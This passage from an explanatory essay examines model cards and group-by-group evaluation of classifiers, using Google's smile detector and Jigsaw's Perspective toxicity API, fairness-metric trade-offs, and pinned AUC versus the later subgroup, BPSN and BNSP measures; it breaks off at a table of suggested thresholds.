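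Privacy is a further reason, for annotators as well as for the people who wrote the comments. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic language, includes tables of individual annotators' age, gender, politics, religion, sexual orientation, and job or degree course. There were only three annotators for each language, so a colleague could probably identify them. Bender and colleagues advise against this and recommend demographic totals for the whole dataset, with ranges instead of exact values when there are few annotators.

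The case against the exemption is that without the training data, outsiders may detect a bias but often can't explain it. Bender and Friedman describe a system that judged the tone of reviews and underrated Mexican restaurants. Explaining this bias depended on knowing that part of the system had learned its word associations from general web text, where "Mexican" often appears near negative words.

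But "general web text" is not much of a secret, and most arguments for the exemption are against releasing the data, which a developer can describe without releasing. Bender and colleagues recommend publishing a data statement for proprietary datasets whenever possible and stating explicitly what is unknown. A developer can also release part of the data, as Jigsaw did with large sets of labelled comments from Wikipedia and news sites. The copyright argument is harder to answer this way, because describing the sources may itself prompt a lawsuit. That risk explains why a developer would prefer to say nothing, but it is a poor reason for readers to accept silence, especially if they wrote some of the text.

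A description is limited to what the developer thought to count. Suppose that outsiders find a detector flagging too many harmless comments about gay people. The training data may have contained too few such comments, as with early Perspective, or annotators may have mislabelled them, as the control pool did with the worried relative. The first fault calls for more comments and the second for new labels, but outsiders cannot tell which one they are seeing. A better minimum for proprietary data would be the number of comments that mention each group, the share of those that annotators marked as toxic, and a summary of who the annotators were. This would fit in a small table, and the developer would not have to publish any comments.

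## Performance reported group by group

A description of the training data can suggest which people a model might misjudge, but only a test shows whether it does. Mitchell and colleagues therefore based the results part of the card on disaggregated evaluation. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term for evaluations that assess and report a system's performance separately for different groups of people. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted separate results for different conditions, such as lighting.

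### What an overall rate hides

Suppose a developer tests a comment detector on 1,000 harmless comments, 100 of which mention an identity group such as Muslims or gay people.

| Harmless comments | Number | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No identity group mentioned | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| Identity group mentioned | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 85 | 8.5% |

A card that gave only the overall rate of 8.5% would be accurate but would not describe either kind of comment. The overall rate is close to the 5% for comments that mention no group because nine in ten comments are of that kind. The other tenth, which mention a group, account for almost half of the mistakes.

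A website can also use the separate rates, but not the combined 8.5%, to estimate how often the detector would wrongly flag harmless comments on its own pages. If half of the harmless comments on a forum mention an identity group, and the two rates carry over, the detector will wrongly flag 22.5% of all harmless comments there.

How a developer expresses a gap between groups affects how large it looks. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a system that misses 1% of women and 10% of non-binary people. The success rates of 99% and 90% both sound good and differ by only nine percentage points, but the system fails non-binary people ten times as often as women.

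### How far to trust a group's rate

The 100 comments that mention a group are a sample, and another 100 would probably give a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 40 flags in 100 comments, the interval runs from roughly 30% to 50%. If the developer had found only ten such comments and the detector had flagged four, the observed rate would still be 40%, but the interval would run from roughly 17% to 69%.

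Even that wide interval lies above the 5% for other comments, so the developer could be fairly confident that there was a gap, though not about its size. With two flags in ten, the interval would start at about 6%, so there might be hardly any gap. Even with zero flags in ten, the true rate could be above 25%. To estimate a rate of about 40% to within five points either way, the developer would need about 370 harmless comments for each group.

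Mitchell and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to calculate the intervals on their smile detector's card. A computer draws many new test sets from the original one, at random and with repeats, recalculates the error rate for each, and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. This works for almost any metric, but it fails when a small group has no errors, because every redrawn set would also have none and the interval would run from 0% to 0%.

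An interval of this kind covers only the uncertainty from randomly sampling test examples. It doesn't account for wrong labels, or for a test set that doesn't resemble the comments on a particular website.

### Factors, metrics and thresholds

A face detector may do worse with a certain lens, in dim light or in humid air, so the factors section of a card covers instruments and surroundings as well as groups. If developers did not test a factor that is likely to matter, Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to explain why. For example, skin type is relevant to face detection, but a developer may have no test photographs labelled by skin type.

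Factors can also interact. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin, so a developer who tests only well-lit photographs will miss that gap. A gap between groups can have a cause other than the factor used to define them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that face recognition systems failed to match photographs of Asian people more often than those of Black or white people, but noted that the groups also differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs in each pair.

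Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations from confirmatory ones, which test a hypothesis and account for every other factor that could affect the result. They consider most well-known disaggregated evaluations exploratory. Most tables on model cards are probably exploratory too, and are better at showing where a model fails than why.

The four error rates that Mitchell and colleagues recommended are calculated from the numbers of true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). For a smile detector, a true positive is a smiling person whom the detector labels as smiling.

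| Error rate | Formula | Meaning for a smile detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of unsmiling people labelled as smiling |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of smiling people labelled as not smiling |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | Share of "smiling" labels that are wrong |
| False omission rate | FN / (FN + TN) | Share of "not smiling" labels that are wrong |

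The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both are calculated from the same mistakes, divided by different totals. Even the published smile-detector card defines the false discovery rate in words that sound more like the false positive rate.

All four rates depend on the decision threshold, so the card has to state it. For models that output a score, Mitchell and colleagues suggested comparing the spread of scores in each group, or using a threshold-free measure such as pinned AUC, which appears on their card for Perspective.

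### The smile detector's card

Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the smile detector in 2018 by further training a face-recognition neural network to recognise smiles. The training and test photographs came from CelebA, which Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) describe in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* as a collection of 202,599 images of 10,177 people, with 40 yes-or-no labels for each image, such as "smiling", "young" and "male".

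The card lists eight relevant factors: gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. Mitchell and colleagues tested only gender and age, because no public dataset of smiles had labels for the rest. They reported all four error rates, with bootstrap intervals, for men and women, for younger and older people, and for the combinations. They set the threshold at 0.5, where all four rates were between 4% and 14%.

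The detector had a high false discovery rate for older men, meaning that a large share of the faces it labeled "smiling" were not smiling. Its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole, so it missed a larger share of their smiles.

The card presents these results as charts. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019), which shares four authors with the model card paper, gives exact figures for a similar detector, another smile classifier trained on CelebA, also with a threshold of 0.5. The table gives the published accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, rounded. The other rows are calculated from those figures.

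| | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 17% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 11% |
| Share of people smiling | 56% | 40% |
| False discovery rate | 12% | 17% |
| False omission rate | 7% | 8% |

This detector is almost equally accurate for men and women, but the model card shows that it misses men's smiles more than twice as often as women's. Whether it seems better or worse at avoiding false smiles on men depends on the metric. In 1,000 photographs of men and 1,000 of women, it would wrongly report a smile for about 72 men and 72 women. Fewer men than women smile in these photographs, so these errors are a smaller share of unsmiling faces for men than for women, but a larger share of reported smiles.

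Some of these errors may be correct answers that the test counted as mistakes because the image was mislabeled. When Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, the two disagreed about whether the person was smiling in 141 of them. CelebA's own labels are probably more consistent than that, but among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, 196 had contradictory smile labels, so at least 1.9% of the labels on those faces must be wrong.

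Because of the errors on older men, Mitchell and colleagues doubted that the detector would suit a diverse audience and suggested training it further on images of older men. They thought it would be most useful where finding a smile matters more than noticing the absence of one, as in an app that picks out "fun moments" from a photo collection.

This last recommendation follows less clearly from the results, since an app that looks for smiles would leave out smiling men more often than smiling women. A better argument for it is that mistakes do little harm there, because an overlooked photograph is still in the collection. The card also lists describing photographs to blind people as an intended use. It doesn't connect this use with the high false discovery rate for older men, which matters much more here because a blind user can't easily check whether an older man described as smiling really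 is.

### When fair rates conflict

Different definitions of fairness require different error rates to be equal across groups, so a table of error rates does not provide a single test of fairness. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed two definitions in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Equality of opportunity is less demanding because it applies only to people who merit the good outcome. For example, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group.

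Mitchell and colleagues equated equality of opportunity with equal false negative rates. That fits loans, where a positive result is good news, but a positive result from an abuse detector means it has flagged someone's comment. For the people who write comments, equality of opportunity would mean that harmless comments from every group have the same chance of staying up, so the false positive rates should be equal. The detector that flagged 5% of harmless comments in one group and 40% in the other fails this test. Equal false negative rates would matter to the targets of abuse, who want the detector to catch abuse aimed at them as often as it catches abuse aimed at others.

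*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) discusses a third definition, predictive parity. It requires a positive result to be equally likely to be correct in every group, which means equal precision and therefore equal false discovery rates. This usually conflicts with equalized odds when the share of positive cases, or base rate, differs between groups.

Suppose a detector scores 1,000 comments about football, 100 of them toxic, and 1,000 about religion, 300 of them toxic. On both topics it catches 80% of the toxic comments, and 80% of its flags are correct.

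| | Football | Religion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic comments | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless comments | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

With precision fixed at 80%, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. The detector has more toxic comments to catch on religion, so it also makes more wrong flags, and these fall on fewer harmless comments. Someone who writes a harmless comment about religion is almost four times as likely to have it flagged. The developer could equalise the false positive rates only by letting precision or recall differ. Chouldechova expressed the relationship as an equation, which in terms of the card's error rates is:

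False positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FDR the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector makes no false positives.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

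Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. A score should mean the same probability in every group, so that 0.7 means a 70% chance in each. The average score of positive cases should be the same across groups, and so should the average score of negative cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect, and all three can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The proof covers human judges as well as software.

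Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, even with unlimited, representative data. They recommend adding comparisons that adjust for such differences. For instance, a developer could give some comments more weight so that two sets have the same mix of topics, then check whether the performance gap remains. Because an adjusted comparison can still make a badly trained model look fine, they recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary results. If the test data are a skewed selection, such as only the comments that users reported, both kinds of comparison may be invalid without assumptions about how the data were selected.

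Different base rates do not excuse every gap, though. In the earlier example, the false positive rate was eight times as high for comments that mentioned an identity group. If 10% of the other comments were toxic, a detector with equal precision and recall on both sets of comments would show a gap that large only if about 47% of the comments mentioning a group were toxic. A reader can check this only if the card gives the base rate for each group. Even if the figure were 47%, the detector would still be flagging 40% of the harmless comments that mention a group, and the people who wrote them would have good reason to object.

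### Who decides which group someone belongs to

To report results by race or gender, someone has to assign people to categories. Mitchell and colleagues preferred labels that people had chosen for themselves, or labels clearly marked as other people's perceptions. If neither was available, they suggested using public figures whose identities are publicly known. For the smile detector, they used annotators' judgments of gender and age from the photographs and disclosed this on the card. Wu and colleagues had two annotators repeat the exercise. The two disagreed about "male" in 23 of 1,000 images and about "young" in 169, so which photographs count as showing older men depends quite a lot on the annotator.

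Barocas and colleagues see problems with every source of demographic labels. Official documents may record a gender the person rejects, and self-reported labels are often unavailable. Guessing from appearance can be inaccurate, and it suggests that all members of a group look alike. Developers can avoid some of these problems by using visible traits such as skin tone or hair length, but then they learn little about whether the system treats women worse than men.

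Denton and colleagues objected to CelebA's "male" label because reporting results by a gender binary "implicitly condones" sorting people into two opposite categories. They refused to generate images that varied this trait, but they still published error rates by the label. Those figures revealed that their detector missed men's smiles twice as often as women's. Publishing them seems right if the card also states that the labels record perceived gender and that the results leave out non-binary people.

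Developers can test a comment detector group by group without personal information about the commenters if they group comments by the identities mentioned in them. But they cannot tell from this test whether the detector flags harmless comments by gay people more often than those by others, because many comments by gay people never mention being gay.

Labels also raise privacy concerns. Barocas and colleagues note that a dataset recording people's group membership can itself be harmful, and that some people may not want an evaluation by group, whatever its benefits. The photographer usually chooses the licence for a photograph on the web, so the people in it may never have agreed to anything. Mitchell and colleagues advised developers to consult privacy and legal experts, and suggested differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can identify an individual from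 them. The noise distorts results most for small groups, whose results are already the least certain.

### Missing groups and small combinations

A developer can't report results for people who are absent from the test data. When Buolamwini and Gebru were planning their study of gender classifiers, they found that darker-skinned women made up only 7.4% of one existing face dataset and 4.4% of another, so they built their own. Barocas and colleagues think the most flexible solution is to collect new data directly from people, but this is expensive and may further burden groups that are already disadvantaged.

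Another option is to generate the missing examples. Denton and colleagues used an image generator to change one feature of a face at a time, such as age or make-up, and checked whether the smile detector's output changed. This method can test combinations that are rare in real photographs. But the generator had learned from CelebA which features tend to go together, so adding heavy make-up sometimes also removed a beard or changed the hair. The developer then can't be sure which change affected the detector.

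Separate results for each characteristic can miss a problem that affects a combination of them. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with Emma DeGraffenreid's failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges observed that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for factory jobs. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so the figures for women and for Black people both looked fine even though Black women had no chance of a job.

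The number of combinations grows quickly. Two genders and two age groups make four, and adding the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, makes 24. With 24 separate 95% intervals, a developer should expect about one to miss the true rate by chance. Each added attribute also makes the groups smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) used a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women, 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, eight had fewer than ten patients each.

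Developers often leave out very small groups or merge them into a category called "other". Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate each group's result partly from related groups. If a test set included only six Hispanic women over 80, their estimate would also draw on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. In the researchers' tests, this was considerably more accurate than calculating each group's rate separately, especially for small groups. The drawback is that data from six patients has little effect on the estimate, which stays close to the results for the related groups. If a model fails only Hispanic women over 80, this method could understate the problem, and the developer would need to test the model on more patients from that group.

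## The 2019 example card for Perspective API

Testers can compare groups without collecting personal information by changing only the group named in a sentence. Mitchell and colleagues used this method for their second sample card, which covers Perspective. Google and Jigsaw launched Perspective in February 2017 as an API, a service that returns a score for each comment a website sends it. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, the model had learned from hundreds of thousands of labelled comments, and The New York Times was already testing a version. The newspaper's moderators read about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles.

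### The card, field by field

| Section | Contents of the Perspective card |
| --- | --- |
| Model details | A convolutional neural network (a type that picks up local patterns, such as short runs of words), developed by Jigsaw in 2017 to predict how likely people are to perceive a comment as toxic |
| Intended use | "A wide range of use cases", such as supporting human moderators and giving feedback to authors; not for fully automated moderation or judgements about specific individuals |
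| Factors | Terms for frequently attacked groups, with a focus on sexual orientation, gender identity and race |
| Metrics | Pinned AUC |
| Evaluation data | Artificial sentences made from templates |
| Training data | Proprietary, but including comments from forums such as Wikipedia and The New York Times, with crowdsourced labels |
| Quantitative analyses | Charts of pinned AUC for versions 1 and 5 of the model |
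| Ethical considerations | Five values that guide the team (community, transparency, inclusivity, privacy and topic-neutrality), and a note that the model ignores a user's history for privacy reasons |
| Caveats and recommendations | The artificial sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments |

The training data section also defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" comment that is likely to make the reader leave a discussion.

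At the launch, Google had suggested that publishers could use the scores to pick out comments for moderators, to show commenters as they typed how their comment might come across, or to let readers sort a discussion by toxicity. The card doesn't mention sorting by readers, but its phrase "a wide range of use cases" could include it.

The card gives no reason for its two exclusions. It probably excludes automated moderation because wrong flags do harm when nobody checks them. XYZ's *Machine Learning Harassment* describes the algorithm as designed to work under human supervision. It draws on a May 2017 interview with Lucas Dixon, one of Perspective's lead engineers.

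Dixon and colleagues explain why the supervision matters with the example of a detector that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay". If a website deleted high-scoring comments, people would find it hard to discuss any subject that involves the word. If moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others, which would be unfair to the other commenters. If the moderators published comments in batches, the scores might do no harm to commenters.

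The word "fully" makes the exclusion less clear. A website could delete everything that scores above 0.9 and send comments between 0.7 and 0.9 to its moderators. Its operators could call their moderation only partly automated, although nobody reads the deleted comments. A better wording would be that a person should read each comment before the website removes it.

The exclusion of judgements about individuals would cover a forum that ranks its members by average toxicity score to decide whom to ban. Averaging over hundreds of comments can cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that all go in the same direction. A member who often mentions being gay would get a high score each time, and a longer record would only make the forum more confident in a wrong conclusion.

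### A test made from templates

Mitchell and colleagues tested Perspective on an expanded version of a test by Dixon and colleagues, who had written harmless templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", and toxic ones, such as "I hate all [identity]". A program filled the gaps with about 50 terms, such as "gay", "Muslim", "deaf" and "Canadian", to make 77,000 sentences (roughly 1,500 per term), half of them toxic. For the card, Mitchell and colleagues also used combinations of identities.

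Real comments make this kind of comparison difficult because people write about different groups in different ways. In a set of 1.8 million comments that Jigsaw collected later, 8% were toxic overall, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women and 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A detector could do worse on comments about one group because they are harder to judge, or because annotators labelled them less reliably. With templates, every term appears in the same sentences, so a difference in scores can only come from the term. The labels are also beyond reasonable dispute, because a sentence like "I hate all Canadians" is plainly hostile and doesn't need a panel of annotators to judge it.

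However, the test is not very realistic. The toxic templates are blatant and the harmless ones are bland, so it contains no sarcasm, quoted insults or arguments about religion. These sentences are among the easiest for a toxicity detector to classify, so a bad result is strong evidence of a fault, but doing well on them is only weak evidence that a detector can handle a newspaper's comments.

The card's charts show that version 1 of Perspective's model performed poorly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual". In version 5, the latest when Mitchell and colleagues wrote the card, performance was more even across terms. They took this as a reason to update a card with every release. Version 5's results would have given a website that had rejected version 1 because of its chart good reason to reconsider, but they did not apply to websites still using version 1.

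### Where the fault came from

Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the makeup of their training data, which was 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They counted how often each identity term appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column of the table is an estimate from those counts, assuming that 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set. The estimate is rough for the rarer terms.

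| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of comments with the term that were toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

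Google's explanation was that most training comments with identity terms were toxic. In the Wikipedia data this is true only for "gay", but Perspective also learned from other sources, and its full training set may have been more skewed. A model can also learn to associate a word with toxicity when most comments containing it are polite. If the word appears four times as often in toxic comments as in comments overall, treating it as a sign of toxicity can reduce the model's errors on the training data.

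To correct this, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text: 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected terms, enough to bring the toxic share for each term into line with the rest of the data. They didn't pay anyone to label the passages, because published encyclopedia text is rarely abusive. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were harmless. They also matched the passages by length, since toxic comments tend to be short and a model might otherwise learn that only long texts about gay people are harmless.

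By the table's estimate, about 370 of the roughly 640 comments containing "gay" were toxic. Lowering the toxic share to 9.6% would take about 3,200 more harmless texts containing the word, so "gay" probably accounted for most of the added texts.

To check that any improvement didn't come simply from having more data, Dixon and colleagues trained a control model with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. They trained each kind of model ten times and measured how far the error rates for individual terms differed from the overall rates. Adding the targeted passages reduced this variation by 29% for false positive rates and 16% for false negative rates, while adding the random passages reduced neither. AUC on ordinary comments was 0.960 for the original model and 0.959 for the corrected one, so the overall score showed neither the fault nor its correction.

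These results are for a research model, not Perspective. But Mitchell and colleagues attribute version 5's more even performance to the Perspective team's bias mitigation. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) states that Jigsaw built version 6 with the same techniques.

### Pinned AUC

The obvious way to summarise such a test is to calculate an AUC for each term, using only the sentences that contain it. That can miss the fault completely. Suppose a detector gives these scores to eight comments:

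| | Toxic | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background comments | 0.7, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2 |
| Comments naming a group | 0.9, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.85 |

Among the comments naming the group, both toxic ones score higher than both harmless ones, so the AUC within the group is 1. But the detector works poorly on a website that also hosts background comments, because any threshold low enough to catch both toxic background comments also flags both harmless comments naming the group.

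The problem appears only in comparisons across the two rows. A toxic background comment can be paired with a harmless comment about the group in four ways, and the toxic comment scores higher in only one of them (0.8 against 0.75). The AUC for these pairs is 0.25, well below the 0.5 expected from random scoring.

Dixon and colleagues designed pinned AUC to include such comparisons. To calculate it for a group, a developer takes a sample of the comments that name the group, adds an equally large sample drawn from all comments, and works out the AUC of the pooled set. In the example, the pooled set has four toxic and four harmless comments, which make 16 pairs. The detector orders 13 of them correctly, so the pinned AUC is 13/16, or 0.8125.

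The example simplifies the real metric by using background comments that never name the group. The second half of the real pinned set comes from the full data, which includes comments about every group, so a fault that affects one group can lower the figures for the rest. Dixon and colleagues illustrated their metric with simulated comments about tall, average and short people, in which the imaginary detector scored everything about short people too high. The AUC within each group was 0.93. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short", but it was also only 0.84 for "tall" and "average", although the detector treated those two alike. A reader therefore has to compare the figures for different terms instead of treating any one figure as a grade.

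### Three measures in place of one

Jigsaw researchers, including the inventors of pinned AUC, published *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* on 5 March 2019, about five weeks after Mitchell and colleagues presented the card. The paper warns that pinned AUC can obscure bias unless the mix of toxic and harmless comments is carefully controlled.

For example, suppose the pinned set has eight background comments, half of them toxic, and eight comments about the group. Within each cell of the table, the scores are the same as for the eight comments above, in the same proportions. If six of the group's eight comments are toxic, the pinned AUC is 0.90. If only two are toxic, it is 0.70. The detector is the same in both cases, but its fault concerns harmless comments about the group, and more pairs include those comments in the second case. The template test avoids this problem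 because half the sentences for every term are toxic, so the card's comparisons between terms are sound. On real comments, pinned AUC would tend to be highest for the groups that attract the most abuse, which most need an accurate test.

Pinned AUC also does not show whether the detector scores a group's comments too high or too low. If it scored the group's toxic comments at 0.05 and 0.15 and the harmless ones at 0.01 and 0.02, it would let abuse of the group through instead of flagging harmless remarks, but the pinned AUC would still be 0.8125.

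Borkan and colleagues replaced the single figure with three AUCs, each covering one kind of comparison. In the names of the AUCs, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

| Measure | Comments compared | What a low value means | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup AUC | The group's toxic and harmless comments | The detector can't tell abuse from harmless remarks within the group | 1 |
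| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Toxic background comments and the group's harmless comments | The detector will wrongly flag harmless comments about the group | 0.25 |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Harmless background comments and the group's toxic comments | The detector will miss abuse that mentions the group | 1 |

The pooled set also contains pairs made only of background comments, for which the AUC is 1. With equal numbers of each kind of comment, the pinned AUC is the average of these four figures, (1 + 0.25 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.8125. The three high figures hide the very low one. The separate measures also don't depend on how many of a group's comments are toxic, because each compares one set of toxic comments with one set of harmless ones.

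In 2019 Jigsaw ran a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, and scored the entries on a combination of overall AUC and the three new measures. Vasserman reports in *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides about Jigsaw's work, that more than 3,000 teams took part.

### Results on templates and on real comments

When Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to versions 1 and 6 of Perspective's model, they began with the template sentences. Subgroup AUC was at least 0.98 for all of the 20 worst-performing terms in both versions, so the model could tell abuse from politeness within each group. The trouble was in BPSN AUC:

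| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Version 1 usually gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence about someone else. Version 6 did far better, though its results for "gay" were still worse than for other terms.

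Borkan and colleagues also proposed two measures, called average equality gaps, for shifts in scores that are too small to put harmless comments above toxic ones. One compares only harmless sentences. Without bias, a harmless sentence containing "gay" would score higher than a harmless sentence about another group half the time. In version 1 it did so about 98% of the time, and in version 6 about 97%. The harmless sentences about gay people had dropped below most of the toxic ones but still scored above nearly all the other harmless ones. This matters little to a website that flags only high scores, but if readers sort comments by toxicity, as Google had suggested, harmless comments that mention being gay would move towards the bottom of the page.

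Jigsaw then turned to real comments. It had 1.8 million from a platform called Civil Comments, and people had marked the identities mentioned in 450,000 of them. Human labels can capture phrases such as "same-sex marriage", which a search for listed terms would miss. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that most comments received toxicity ratings from three to ten people. It also quotes Jigsaw's engineers as saying that synthetic comments "do not capture any of the complexity and variety of real comments".

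The real comments revealed more bias than the templates had. In comments of under 100 characters, version 1's scores for harmless and toxic remarks about gay and lesbian people overlapped almost entirely. Version 6 did better on most groups' short comments, as one would expect, since Jigsaw had added most of its extra training text at short lengths. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. The bias had been milder in longer comments to begin with, but Borkan and colleagues acknowledged that the added text might not have reduced it there. One of Vasserman's slides read "Synthetic data shows real improvement!" and another read "Real data shows mixed results".

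The results for Black people cast the most doubt on the template method. On the templates, the BPSN AUC for "black" was nearly perfect in both versions. In real comments, however, Black people were among the groups with the strongest bias towards toxicity, and the results for short comments about them did not improve between versions 1 and 6. Jigsaw had added no harmless training text for "black", presumably because the word was hardly more common in toxic comments than in others. The template test and the remedy both dealt with single words, so both could miss a fault that depended on how people discuss race.

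### The card against its own template

Mitchell and colleagues deserve credit for reporting version 1's failures on the card alongside the results of a better version. Their caveat about synthetic data was also honest, and later results supported it. It is fair to judge the card by the prompts in the same paper, because other developers were meant to copy it. It would be harsh to expect complete documentation, since the card was an illustration in a research paper.

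Those prompts call for test data that represent typical use as well as challenging cases. The card has no results on real comments. Jigsaw's large set with identity labels came out a few months too late, but Dixon and colleagues had already tested their research model on ordinary Wikipedia comments. A similar test of Perspective, even one that reported only an overall AUC, would have given a newspaper some idea of how well the model worked on real comments.

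The card wouldn't help a newspaper choose a threshold either. Most customers did pick one, though Jigsaw's researchers had a reasonable argument for a metric without one, since customers could set their own threshold or use the scores only for sorting. Vasserman gives the example of a naively trained model that scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82. A website would flag that announcement with a threshold of 0.7 but not with one of 0.9. A small table could have given the false positive rates for each term at two or three common thresholds. The card also doesn't mention confidence intervals, which the smile detector's card has.

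The card gives less information about the training data than even the minimum for proprietary models. It names two sources but has no figures for groups. XYZ adds The Economist and The Guardian to the sources. Dixon and colleagues had already published figures for groups in the Wikipedia comments. The card cites their paper, so a determined reader could find the figures, but most people consult a card so that they don't have to read the paper.

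The card says only that the labels were crowdsourced, with no further detail about the annotators. Jigsaw may not have known much more. *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, a page from Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, states that "we typically know little about the annotators" and that crowdsourcing platforms rarely supply accurate demographic details. The difficulty is understandable, but a sentence about it on the card would have warned readers that nobody had checked whose idea of toxicity the model had learned.

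The prompts for the ethical considerations section cover who might be harmed, how badly and how likely that is, but the card lists Jigsaw's five values, which address none of this. The obvious risk to include was that websites might suppress harmless comments by and about gay people, since the charts on the same card showed why this could happen.

Finally, the card covers few groups. It focuses on sexual orientation, gender identity and race, although the original list of template terms also included religions and disabilities. It also doesn't state which language the results are for, which mattered more as Perspective expanded beyond English. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* found that a comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French.

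Swapping identity terms also cannot reveal bias against a way of speaking, because people seldom name their own group when they write in its dialect. In August 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute had found that Perspective often classified comments in African American English as toxic. *Recourse for Reclamation* (2024) cites later work that found high false positive rates for the friendly mock insults that some queer people exchange.

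Fortune reported that Jigsaw responded to the dialect study by citing model cards as a technique that had helped reduce unintended bias in Perspective. But publishing a card doesn't change a model's scores. The scores for "gay" and "lesbian" improved because Jigsaw had added harmless passages containing those words to the training data. The passages came from Wikipedia articles, so they would have taught the model very little about African American English.

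## How Perspective was used, compared with what its documentation said

Jigsaw continued to document Perspective after the 2019 example card. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw published further model cards, advice on thresholds and a partial account of the model's architecture, which they consider unusually open for a commercial service. Many published results that relied on Perspective are nevertheless doubtful, because Jigsaw had left out something users needed to know, because users disregarded what it had published, or because the model had changed since anyone last described or tested it.

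### The later documentation

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity in almost the same words as the 2019 card. It also lists 18 supported languages and other scores, such as insult, threat and identity attack. Jigsaw's *A Guide to Help You Get Started with Perspective API* advises always using the service "to support and scale human moderators, never to replace them". Conversation AI's research page gives the reason, which the 2019 card omitted: "the models make too many errors".

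The software project ModsysML copied parts of Jigsaw's developer pages into its own manual, and this copy has more detail. Its "uses to avoid" are the two exclusions from the 2019 card, fully automated moderation and judgements about a person's character. It also warns that the models sometimes give higher scores to comments containing words such as "black", "muslim", "feminist" or "gay". The suggested thresholds depend on the user:

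| User | Suggested threshold |
| --- | --- |
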